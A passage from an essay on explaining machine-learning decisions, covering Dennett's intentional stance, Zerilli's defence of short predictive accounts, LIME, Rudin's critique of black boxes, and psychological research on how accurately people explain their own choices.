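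Jerry Fodor, a realist, drew the much stronger conclusion that the stance works because brains contain sentences in an internal language of thought, one for each belief, and the physical processes linking these sentences mirror the steps of reasoning. In 1981 Dennett considered this a reasonable hypothesis and expected some loose version of it to prove correct. The main argument for it was that a finite brain copes with an unlimited range of situations, and nobody could describe in any detail another way to do that. But Dennett insisted that only the pattern in behaviour was beyond doubt, and that a matching pattern in the brain was a separate claim. The argument that there is no alternative is much weaker now that neural networks produce fluent language without anyone having programmed an internal language into them, although this doesn't settle what structures the networks form.

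By 1991 Dennett was defending another explanation, which he shared with the philosopher Paul Churchland. Beliefs may seem definite because people have to express a complicated, graded state of the brain in separate words. Dennett illustrated this with a picture in which black dots clustered loosely around five positions. A program repeatedly picked a narrow window of three dots at random and changed them all to the majority colour. Crisp bars gradually appeared, although the process that produced the original dots had no crisp boundaries. If this explanation is right, a sincere statement of belief can be a useful guide to behaviour without having a counterpart inside the speaker. Churchland went further and expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs. Dennett doubted that a more accurate theory would be quick enough to use.

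Dennett called his position mild realism. Beliefs are real because the pattern in behaviour is real, and they need not be separate objects in the head. Millhouse finds it unclear how much realism this amounts to, and Dennett declined to choose between the labels. On his view, a system that the stance predicts across a wide range of new situations must have internal states that respond to its surroundings and guide what it does, as the enriched thermostat's do. Such success rules out a lectern and, in practice, a giant table, but it cannot distinguish Ruth from Sally. This inference is enough for many purposes, and Zerilli relies on the stance to defend short accounts of machine decisions, but it is not enough for anyone who needs to know where the system will fail.

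Dennett did not think psychology could stop at this level either. A theorist who says that one part of the brain sends a message to another assumes that something there can read it, and so takes out what Dennett called a loan of intelligence. To repay the loan, the theorist has to find the reader and explain how it works in terms of simpler mechanisms, until the explanation no longer depends on any part that understands messages.

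## The case that a short, predictive account is enough

Dennett wanted to know the mechanism because he wanted a complete theory of the mind. A prisoner whom a computer program has classed as high-risk usually only wants to know whether the classification was justified. Zerilli argues that for this purpose a short account in terms of beliefs and goals is often enough, even if it misdescribes what happens inside the program.

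He is defending much of explainable AI, the field that develops methods for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models. Ideally, an explanation would be complete, faithful to how the model computes its output, and easy for the person affected to understand. For a neural network these aims conflict, and most methods give up completeness and some fidelity so that people can follow the explanation. He thinks this is broadly the right choice, though critics call it a defect.

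### The premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. To judge whether a decision was justified, a person needs to know which considerations produced it.
2. An account tells her this if it is brief enough to grasp and lets her predict what the system would do in other cases.
3. Accounts in terms of beliefs and goals can do both.
4. Such an account is therefore often enough, whether or not it describes the mechanism correctly.

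Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that people can judge a system's decision without knowing why the system made it. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move an agent to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. If a hospital uses an algorithm to allocate donated organs, they want the hospital to show that the resulting distribution is morally acceptable, which it can do without explaining the algorithm. But people also care how an institution reaches its decisions. Suppose a bank's program refuses a man a loan because of his surname, and he could not have repaid it anyway. His inability to repay was a good reason to refuse him, but he still has a legitimate complaint. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) similarly argues, about the exercise of power in general, that justifying a decision does not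 show what procedure the decision-makers followed or what evidence they used. At least for parole and lending, it matters which considerations produced the decision.

Zerilli illustrates the value of brevity with the example of a local council that bans tall buildings. Scans of the members' brains during the vote would tell the public less than the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority, such as a wish to protect the area's recreational facilities. A full list of a network's parameters would be about as useful to a prisoner as the scans would be to the public.

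Prediction is a way to check the account. If the stated factors produced the decision, someone who knows them should predict the same decision in a replay, and should do much better than chance on inputs that are new to the system. He asks that the account predict at least as well as the reasons human officials give for their decisions, and admits that nobody may be able to measure how well those reasons predict. He defends this standard partly by arguing that machines in human jobs should meet human norms, and he assumes that machines, unlike officials, have no hidden motives.

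A prisoner cannot carry out this check from a single letter, because it takes many cases. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that it is unreasonable to expect ordinary people to evaluate a model's reliability, and that developers and authorities have to demonstrate it. Likewise, someone with access to the system has to test whether an account is reliable, and the prisoner has to rely on that person.

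Prediction alone would not be enough, since an exact copy of the network would predict every decision without explaining any of them. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes a similar distinction, arguing that current evidence often shows that language models can predict decisions or give reasons for them, but not that the models can explain those decisions. Zerilli thinks that summarising the behaviour as a few beliefs and goals provides the missing understanding.

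His conclusion is about assessing decisions, and he does not claim that an explanation of this kind makes a decision right. Someone who learns that a chess computer moved its knight because it ranked that move highest still needs to know chess to judge the move, and she may conclude that it was a blunder.

### Rules for a parole network

His main example is a neural network that classifies prisoners by their risk of reoffending. The network has 80 inputs, such as age and number of earlier arrests, and three hidden layers of 10, 40 and 4 units, which gives it nearly 1,400 weights. Zerilli treats the facts entered about a prisoner as the network's beliefs about the case, and the generalisations stored in its weights as its background beliefs. Its goal is simply to assign a risk score. He imagines, "very crudely", that it has learned three generalisations:

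- If the offence's seriousness is above *m* and the prisoner's age is above *b*, the risk is high. Otherwise it is low.
- If the number of recorded episodes is above *n*, the risk is high. Otherwise it is low.
- If the prisoner behaved well, the risk is low. Otherwise it is high.

Suppose seriousness ranges from 1 to 10, *m* = 8 and *b* = 21, and consider a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of category 7. The first rule gives low risk because 7 is not above 8 (and 18 is not above 21 either). The rule about episodes also gives low risk, provided *n* is at least 1, and so does the rule about behaviour. An observer who knows only these rules can predict the network's answer without looking at its weights.

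The prediction is easy because all three rules agree. But if the prisoner is a well-behaved 40-year-old with a category 9 offence, the first rule gives high risk and the last gives low risk, and the list doesn't show which one prevails. The network still produces one answer, and to predict it, the account would have to rank the rules or give each a weight, which would make it longer. Zerilli concedes that when many features contribute about equally, a short list may not predict well and a full list may be too long to understand.

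The rules give a critic something to object to. The first counts being over 21 against a prisoner, although reoffending generally becomes less common with age, so a criminologist would want to know where that rule came from. In another of his examples, a tool associates criminality with a prisoner's Hispanic heritage and a sibling's conviction for union picketing. Knowing this would be enough to challenge the tool's decision in court, whatever else the tool did.

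As evidence that real tools can be this predictable, he cites a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of a risk tool with 137 variables. He describes the tool as predictable from age and number of previous convictions. Dressel and Farid showed that a formula with those two variables was about as accurate as the tool at predicting new arrests. This is a weaker result, because a formula can match a tool's accuracy without matching its decisions. Two methods that are each right about 65 per cent of people could disagree in as many as 70 per cent of cases, if they are never wrong about the same person.

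### Approximating a model near one input

In practice the hard part is finding out what a network has learned. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which tries to describe a model's behaviour only in the neighbourhood of one input. For a picture, it works like this:

1. A program divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
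2. It makes many altered copies, greying out a random selection of patches in each, and runs the model on every copy.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. It fits a simple formula that predicts the model's output from which patches are visible.

The formula adds up a number for each visible patch, and the patches with the largest numbers are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that minimises

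Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy, z′ is the list of patches visible in it, f(z) is the model's output, and g(z′) is the formula's prediction of that output. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the copy's distance D from the original grows, and σ sets how quickly. The last term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. In practice it limits the formula to a fixed number of patches.

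Suppose a picture has two patches, the background and the animal. A model gives the label "wolf" a probability of 0.90 when both are visible, 0.85 with only the background, 0.10 with only the animal, and 0.05 with neither. The formula 0.05 + 0.80 × background + 0.05 × animal reproduces all four numbers and attributes the label almost entirely to the background.

Because LIME uses only inputs and outputs, it can be applied to any model. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on simple models that used at most ten features for any prediction, so that they knew which features mattered. On average, LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of them. They also trained two programs to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. On held-out messages from the same collection, the first program scored 94.0 per cent and the second 88.6 per cent, but on web pages from elsewhere the first scored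 57.3 per cent and the second 69.0 per cent. LIME showed that the first relied on words such as "Posting" in the message headers. Although none of the volunteers were specialists, most of those who saw the explanations picked the program that did better on the web pages.

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, show how inaccurate a LIME explanation can be even near a single input. They used a photograph that Google's Inception v3 network labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83 per cent. LIME approximates that probability with a formula that adds up a separate score for each patch of the image, and it gave the two most important patches scores of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first patch visible, the network's probability was 77 per cent. Uncovering the second should have added 30 percentage points according to the formula, but it added 4. Neighbouring patches often carry much the same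 information, and a formula that adds separate scores cannot represent that overlap.

The result also depends on how the program hides a patch. The 77 per cent came from filling each hidden patch with its own average colour, which leaves outlines that the network can still use. When Sokol and Flach filled the hidden patches with black, the network's top two answers became "Siberian husky", at 59 per cent, and "chihuahua", at 17 per cent.

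Babic and colleagues object that LIME merely rationalises individual decisions. The formula that explains why Steve did not get a loan has different coefficients from the one for Stacey, because a straight line can match a curve at one point but not everywhere. Both formulas can still be right, since in a nonlinear model an extra £1,000 of income may help one applicant more than another. The danger is that Steve, or someone advising him, will mistake his formula for the bank's general policy or use it to predict the effect of a large change in his circumstances.

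### Wolves, huskies and snow

LIME's best-known demonstration used a deliberately bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues chose 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a simple classifier, a logistic regression, on features that an existing neural network extracted from the photographs. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

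The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's answers without explanations. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The researchers asked whether the students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which left only the important patches visible, and answered again.

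| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change was large for such a small sample, and the researchers could tell it was in the right direction because they knew what the classifier was doing. But no comparison group looked at the pictures again without explanations, so it is unclear how much of the change came from LIME and how much from looking twice and being asked the same question again. The fault was also one that students could recognise as soon as they saw it.

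Zerilli treats this as a very pure case of explanation by belief, in which the classifier believes that snow indicates a wolf, sees snow, and concludes that the animal is a wolf. Snow has nothing to do with being a wolf, so the explanation is enough for people to reject the classification. However, LIME supplied only the patches, and people added the belief about snow. A belief about light areas at the bottom of a picture would fit the same patches but give a different prediction for a husky on a pale beach. Someone has to test the classifier on such pictures before claiming that the account tracks its behaviour.

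Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects describing black-box models in terms of beliefs. A reason explanation presents a decision as making sense from the decision-maker's own perspective, which assumes that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and that we can sensibly ask why it considered something important. Graff argues that black-box models do not meet these conditions, and that speaking of their reasons may lead users to rely on them too much. This objection counts against the premise about beliefs and goals more than against the conclusion that a short, predictive account is enough. Zerilli allows that explanations that don't mention beliefs can also be sufficient if they are brief and predictive, and "this classifier answers 'wolf' when there is snow" is both.

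### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that people should not approximate opaque models at all when the stakes are high. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes. If a simple explanation always matched the model, people could use the explanation and throw the model away. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent. Someone who does not know which cases those are cannot trust the explanation or, she adds, the model.

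Zerilli accepts that post hoc accounts can mislead, but denies that their imperfect fidelity is what makes them misleading. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* offers some support from science, pointing out that idealised scientific models misrepresent what they describe and still provide genuine understanding. A physicist who ignores air resistance will be right about a falling stone and wrong about a feather, but she knows beforehand that the feather is an exception. A user of LIME normally has no list of exceptions. This is why Flint wanted a good story about an artifact to indicate where it is imprecise. As a partial remedy, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the formula fits the altered copies.

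Rudin's argument is weaker when she moves from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the model. A model may have a long record of correct predictions, and that record does not depend on anyone's explanation of it. She also accepts that post hoc explanations can catch some faults. One network for reading X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on some images and indicated the type of machine. She thinks even an explanation of a black box would have exposed this.

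She proposes using models that people can read instead. One of her examples predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, this model was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error.

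The comparison is good evidence against buying COMPAS, but it doesn't show that a rule list can match a neural network. As Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it would probably be readable if its owner published it. Her work on failures in New York City's electrical grid is better evidence, because algorithms run on the same data differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. She expects differences this small when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as age or number of arrests. But no one has built a readable substitute for a large language model, and Babic and colleagues reply to Rudin that, for images and text, an equally accurate simple model is hard to find and may not exist.

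Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for such decisions. These proposals are compatible with most of what Zerilli argues. His case for short accounts gives no reason to choose an opaque model over an equally accurate interpretable one, and it matters mainly where no such interpretable model is available.

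### An account that cites race

An account can also predict well while citing the wrong factor. Models of reoffending commonly use age and criminal history but not race. Since both are correlated with race in American data, an explanation such as "this person is high-risk because he is black" may predict most of the scores. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS of racial bias. ProPublica fitted a linear formula to the scores and found that race still mattered after accounting for age and criminal history. But COMPAS does not seem to be linear, so the apparent effect of race may only reflect the formula's poor fit.

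A model might class anyone with more than three prior offences as high-risk. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, 400 of 500 defendants from the first might have more than three offences on record, compared with 100 of 500 from the second. The rule "high-risk if from the first neighbourhood" would then agree with the model on 800 of the 1,000 defendants. But changing only the neighbourhood on every form would not change how the model classes anyone.

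Zerilli calls such an account somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts accurately, because it picks up a real correlation that is partly the result of discrimination. It may well be valuable to a researcher studying how the model's scores are distributed, but a defendant needs to know which complaint to make. If the model used race, he can object to that, but if it used his arrests, he has to argue that arrest records are a poor or unfair measure of offending. An account that cites race when the model used arrests leads him to the wrong argument, and it fails the requirement that the stated factors be the ones the model used.

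The remedy is to require the account to predict what happens when someone changes one input and holds the others constant, as well as the outcomes in the cases on file. LIME makes changes of this kind, so if race were an input but didn't affect the model's output, LIME would give it a weight near zero. This test still doesn't require anyone to look inside the model. Its weakness is that some altered cases, such as an 18-year-old with a 20-year criminal record, could never occur, and the model's output for them may reveal little about its output for real people.

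### Errors in rare cases

Even on real cases, average accuracy can hide the errors that matter. Suppose an account predicts a parole network's decisions for 9,900 of 10,000 prisoners and is wrong about the other 100, who were all convicted abroad, where courts grade offences differently. The account is 99 per cent accurate but useless to anyone in that group. A reviewer who checks 100 prisoners at random has about a 37 per cent chance of picking none of them.

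How much an account's accuracy shows also depends on what counts as chance. If the network classes 95 per cent of prisoners as low-risk, an account that always predicts "low" will be right 95 per cent of the time. But it will be wrong about every prisoner refused parole because of a high score, and they are the people most likely to ask for an explanation.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) warns that in high-stakes decisions even one false positive or false negative from a model could be too many. The same applies to errors in the accounts people use to decide whether to challenge a model. Zerilli's comparison with human reasons doesn't address this, because it sets one overall level of accuracy. A more useful standard would require an account to predict well within each group for whom a mistake would be serious, and especially in cases like the one under dispute. Very small groups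 may not provide enough cases to test this, and the account's success elsewhere is then weak evidence that it works for them.

### When a deeper explanation is necessary

Zerilli thinks people need an explanation at the level of the system's design if a short account fails to predict its behaviour reliably.

He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the less a system's workings resemble deliberation, the deeper the explanation people should expect of it. This explains why people demand a full account of a simple scoring formula, though he exempts trivial matters such as the trajectory of a tossed coin. An awkward consequence of the rule is that a bank could reduce the explanation it owes its customers by replacing a simple formula with a neural network. He also acknowledges that people may expect a full account of a simple formula just because it is easy to give. In that case, the rule has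 no bearing on what people are entitled to.

Some correlations make sense only to someone who knows where the data came from. An article in the magazine Nautilus describes a team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, so that the hospital could treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method. The team had also trained a system that produced readable rules, and one rule would have sent home pneumonia patients with asthma, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital's policy was to send these patients to intensive care, which worked so well that they rarely developed severe complications. The data didn't show that the extra care was the reason.

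"Low risk because the patient has asthma" would have been a short account that predicted the system's output. It was enough to alarm the doctors, who knew about asthma. But it could not explain why the correlation existed, and neither could a complete description of the model, because the correlation came from the hospital's policy. The doctors could work out the cause, but Zerilli points out that sometimes nobody can explain a surprising correlation. Even a detailed explanation of the system may then leave reviewers unable to tell whether its decision was justified. He thinks it would be rash to dismiss such a finding just because it is counterintuitive.

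Repairing a malfunction also takes more than a short account, because the repairer has to change the system, not just judge it. If the hospital deleted asthma from its records and retrained the network, inhaler prescriptions would still carry much of the same information. Engineers would have to trace which other inputs the network now used in place of asthma to find out whether it still treated asthma patients as safe.

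## Human self-explanation and the argument for equal standards

Zerilli wants explanations of machine decisions to predict at least as well as the reasons human officials give for their own decisions. How demanding this standard is depends on how good those human reasons are. People are also opaque systems that explain themselves. A judge can say why she refused parole, but she cannot observe the processes in her brain that led to the refusal. Psychologists test explanations like hers by influencing people's behaviour and then asking them why they acted as they did.

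### Stockings, detergents and a job applicant

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known experiment, in which researchers posing as market surveyors in a shop asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when they explained their choice, and almost all denied it had any effect when the interviewer asked about it directly.

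In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had picked to bring a particular answer to mind later. For example, students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Over eight such pairs, the average frequency of the intended answer rose from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

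People can also credit the wrong cause. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution to find was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Just under a third of them mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found useless. All of these people said that the twirling had helped and the swinging cord had not.

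Nisbett and Wilson conclude that when people are asked to explain themselves, they judge which possible causes are plausible, using theories that most people in their culture share, rather than recalling their own thinking. If so, an outsider who knows nothing about a person's thoughts should explain her judgments as well as she does. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a file about a woman applying for a job as a counsellor. They varied five facts, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Readers of the file rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how each fact had affected each rating. Other people, who had not seen the file, predicted the effects from a one-line description of each fact.

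The researchers compared the answers using correlations. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no such relationship.

| Quality rated | Readers' reports and the actual effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

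Readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but outsiders did equally well, and their guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual effects. It is common knowledge that good grades make a person seem intelligent. For the other qualities, readers and outsiders made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

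### Reasons for choices people did not make

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga found a more extreme case in a patient known as P.S., whom he and Joseph LeDoux describe in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). Surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the patient's brain to control his epilepsy. A picture that Gazzaniga flashed to the right of the patient's gaze therefore reached only the left hemisphere, which controls speech in most people, and a picture on the left reached only the right hemisphere.

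Gazzaniga showed a chicken's claw to the left hemisphere of P.S., a patient with a divided brain, and a snowy scene to the right. He then asked P.S. to point to related pictures among several that both hemispheres could see. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel, which went with the snow. When Gazzaniga asked why, P.S. replied that the claw went with the chicken, "and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed". His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had no information about the snow, but he did not say that he was unsure. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false explanation without realizing that one has made it up. The case shows that a person can explain an action fluently and confidently without access to its real cause, although a single patient with a divided brain cannot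 show how often other people confabulate.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues describe a similar effect in people with intact brains. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three of the fifteen rounds he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other one.

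Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13 per cent of the 354 rounds that had one. Including people who said afterwards that they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. Those who could look at the faces for as long as they liked noticed more often than those who had two or five seconds. Participants who missed the swap explained why they had preferred a face that they had rejected. One man said that he liked earrings, although the woman he had originally chosen wore none. The researchers call this choice blindness. They found no difference between the explanations from swapped and unswapped rounds in how emotional, specific or certain they were.

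A listener therefore cannot tell from how someone explains a choice whether she has made the explanation up. But the experiment doesn't show that people make up their reasons when nobody has tricked them. In an ordinary round, someone might remember that she liked a face for its smile. After a swap, she is holding misleading evidence and has little reason to suspect the experimenter.

### Objections to the stocking experiment

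Position may not have influenced the shoppers in the way Nisbett and Wilson assumed. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, suggest that people examined the stockings from left to right and compared each pair with the previous ones. A shopper might compare each new pair only with her current favourite and, since they are identical, switch half the time. She would then end up with the last pair half the time, but with the first pair only if she declined to switch three times in a row, which has a probability of 1/8. This four-to-one ratio is close to what Nisbett and Wilson found, although the shopper has no preference for the right-hand side. They themselves mention the habit of shopping around as a possible explanation.

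Such a shopper can honestly say that she judged quality and ignored position. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, which is the proper object of introspection. The shopper would still be wrong to say that position made no difference, because rearranging the stockings would probably have changed her choice. How much this mistake matters depends on why she was asked. Her answer is fair to someone who wants to know what she was thinking about, but it would mislead a shopkeeper deciding how to arrange the shelf.

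The study of the job applicant has a different weakness, which is that each correlation compares group averages for only five facts. If these are treated as a sample of all the facts that might matter, a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value from about −0.86 to 0.90. Other psychologists reanalysed the data and concluded that the readers did have access to their own mental processes.

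Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although they say their own predictions were no better than their subjects'. They also acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. But these objections do not discredit all the evidence. They have little bearing on Maier's cord experiment, for example, and Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences.

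Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, propose a model that would explain why some self-reports are accurate and others are not. In this model, people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory. Someone who works out 17 × 6 aloud may say "60, 42, 102", and these numbers are the steps she is using. Putting a mental picture into words takes extra work but need not change the thinking. If an experimenter asks for reasons, or for anything else she would not normally attend to, she has to infer the answer, and the request may also change how she performs the task. The shoppers had to infer their answers because they had paid no attention to the effect of position.

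Some retrospective reports can also be good evidence. If a person merely agrees that she broke a problem into smaller goals, she may be guessing. If she immediately describes particular goals that fit the problem and her other behaviour, her answer is harder to explain unless she remembers them. Nisbett and Wilson do not rule this out. They limit their claim to questions asked seconds or minutes after a response, and they concede that people might do better if someone warned them to watch their thinking or interrupted them in the middle of it.

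### Measuring how well people know their own priorities

Recent experiments have found much more accurate self-reports. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices, each between two rental homes. A table listed nine features of each home, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much each feature had mattered to them. A similar study used films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. About 240 people in each study remained in the analysis.

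To find out what had actually mattered, the researchers fitted mathematical models to each person's choices. In the fullest model, the value of a home is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where x₁ to x₉ describe its features and w₁ to w₉ are the weights that the person gives them. The person tends to choose the home with the higher value. Other models represented shortcuts, such as choosing by a single feature or giving equal weight to every feature that matters at all. Only 40 per cent of participants seemed to use the full model. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, which probably made people look less self-aware than they were.

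The average correlation between the weights a person reported and the weights that best fitted her choices was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for films. Around half the participants in the studies of homes had used only one feature, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about whether they had used each shortcut. Between 35 and 47 per cent described their whole method correctly, compared with about 17 per cent by chance.

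Morris and colleagues also applied a stricter version of the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. They showed outsiders all 100 of another person's choices and paid them to work out the weights. The outsiders' average correlation was 0.17 lower than the choosers' for homes and 0.25 lower for films. So the choosers knew something they could not have learned just by watching their own choices or applying theories that everyone shares. They might still have relied on private theories about themselves, such as "I would hate a small home". The researchers think this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

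These results surprised specialists. The researchers described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more.

The conditions favoured accurate reports. The table listed every feature that could matter, and the researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing. They did not test whether people would notice an influence outside the table, but suggest that future studies do so with subtle visual cues. A person could therefore do very well in this experiment and still be wrong about why they chose a particular pair in the stockings study.

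Accuracy also varied from person to person, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. People's questionnaire ratings of their own insight did not predict their accuracy, so an employer could not find reliable self-observers by asking people how well they know themselves.

### Which self-reports are reliable

People explain themselves most accurately when they report what they were attending to, what they intended, and how they weighed considerations someone had set out for them. They also do well when the cause is obvious, as when a man dislikes a stranger because the stranger hit him. Training may help too, since clinicians and stockbrokers can partly describe how they weigh different factors in their professional judgments. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that these experts are repeating rules they learned, which would make their reports accurate without any self-observation.

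Reports are much worse when the cause seems irrelevant or the person never noticed it. People overlook the order in which they saw things, the things that did not happen, and another person's posture or tone of voice. In one experiment, students watched an interview in which a teacher with a European accent behaved either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the warm version found his accent attractive, and most of those who saw the cold version found it irritating. The second group denied that disliking him had affected their opinion of his accent and said instead that the accent had made them dislike him.

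People can also fail to notice that they have changed their minds. In a 1973 study, high-school students discussed whether to bus children between schools to achieve racial integration, and a group member secretly working for the researchers argued against their shared view. Most of those who had supported busing changed sides. The researchers then asked them to recall their original opinions, warning that they would check the answers. On average, these students remembered having opposed busing all along.

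A parole board member's explanation of her decision can mix more and less reliable claims. If she says she gave more weight to the offence than to the prisoner's age, and both were in the file she read, she may well be right. A claim that his manner at the hearing made no difference would deserve much less trust, even if she were sincere.

### The case for equal standards

Zerilli argues that when a machine takes over a decision from a human official, the same norms should apply to it unless there is a reason to treat it differently. We accept officials' explanations in terms of beliefs and goals, so we should accept comparable explanations of machines. He adds that people and neural networks are opaque in the same way, since both can be explained only by what Marr called Type 2 theories, so it is hard to justify demanding deeper explanations from only one of them.

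Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) had already defended this position in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They suspect that people overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are, and so ask too much of machines. If they are right, some proposals for regulating artificial intelligence could set a higher standard than is necessary or helpful. They also argue, as Zerilli later did with his example of the council, that a decision-maker's internal structure is usually irrelevant to whether a decision was justified.

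Research on self-explanation supports the claim that the reasons people give are imperfect, but it leaves open what to do about it. If an official's reasons are unreliable, one response is to accept equally unreliable explanations from machines, and another is to demand better evidence about both. Institutions often do the latter. A judge whose brother is on trial must withdraw from the case even if she sincerely believes she can be fair. Examiners mark papers without seeing the candidates' names, and an employer accused of discrimination may have to produce statistics on whom it hired. These rules exist because institutions do not treat a person's own explanation as sufficient. A machine held to the same standard would therefore face similar checks, even if it could offer a plausible reason for its decision.

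The standard for human reasons may also be higher than Zerilli expected, and easier to measure. Morris and colleagues have measured how accurately people report their reasons for one kind of choice, and their method could be adapted to officials. Researchers could ask parole officers to decide a hundred realistic cases and say how much each entry in the files mattered, then compare those answers with the decisions. They could then use the same files to test explanations of a network that makes parole decisions. Experimenters have started to ask language models for similar reports about themselves.

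### Similar brains and different errors

One reply to the argument for equal standards is that people have similar brains, which helps them anticipate one another's mistakes, as in Stich's lemonade stand example, but does not help them anticipate a neural network's. Two systems can be equally hard to explain and still fail in different places, so equal opacity does not show that the same short account is equally safe to rely on in both cases.

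This advantage is limited because a shared theory of human behaviour makes a false explanation sound right to both the speaker and the listener. In the study of the job applicant, outsiders' predictions closely matched the readers' reports even where the reports were wrong. Familiarity helps people predict common human mistakes, such as forgetting or overlooking something, but it is little help with influences that seem irrelevant to everyone.

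### Responsibility and commitment

Unlike a network used for parole decisions, an official can also lose her job or face a court if she lies about her reasons. Zerilli thinks the comparison favours the network, because he assumes that only people have hidden motives. His example is a parole officer who would secretly benefit from leniency towards a prisoner she is connected with. The assumption is reasonable for the simple networks he discusses, but less so for a chatbot whose training rewards answers that people approve of.

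The threat of punishment gives an official a reason to be honest, but it does not make her explanation accurate. The shoppers and P.S. gave wrong explanations without lying. Responsibility means that someone must answer for the decision, pay compensation or change the procedure. The authority that uses a network can take on this role, as long as the law does not let it blame the software. This reply is therefore a better argument for rules about who is liable for a machine's decisions than for deeper explanations of them.

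Giving a reason also commits a person to applying it in similar cases. If a parole board member says that she refused parole because the prisoner had broken his release conditions twice, lawyers can ask why she released another man who had done the same. She then has a motive to apply the reason consistently in future, even if it was not her real reason the first time. Research on choice blindness offers some evidence that people can become consistent in this way without outside pressure. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2014), people who had accepted a swapped photograph as their own choice became more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again.

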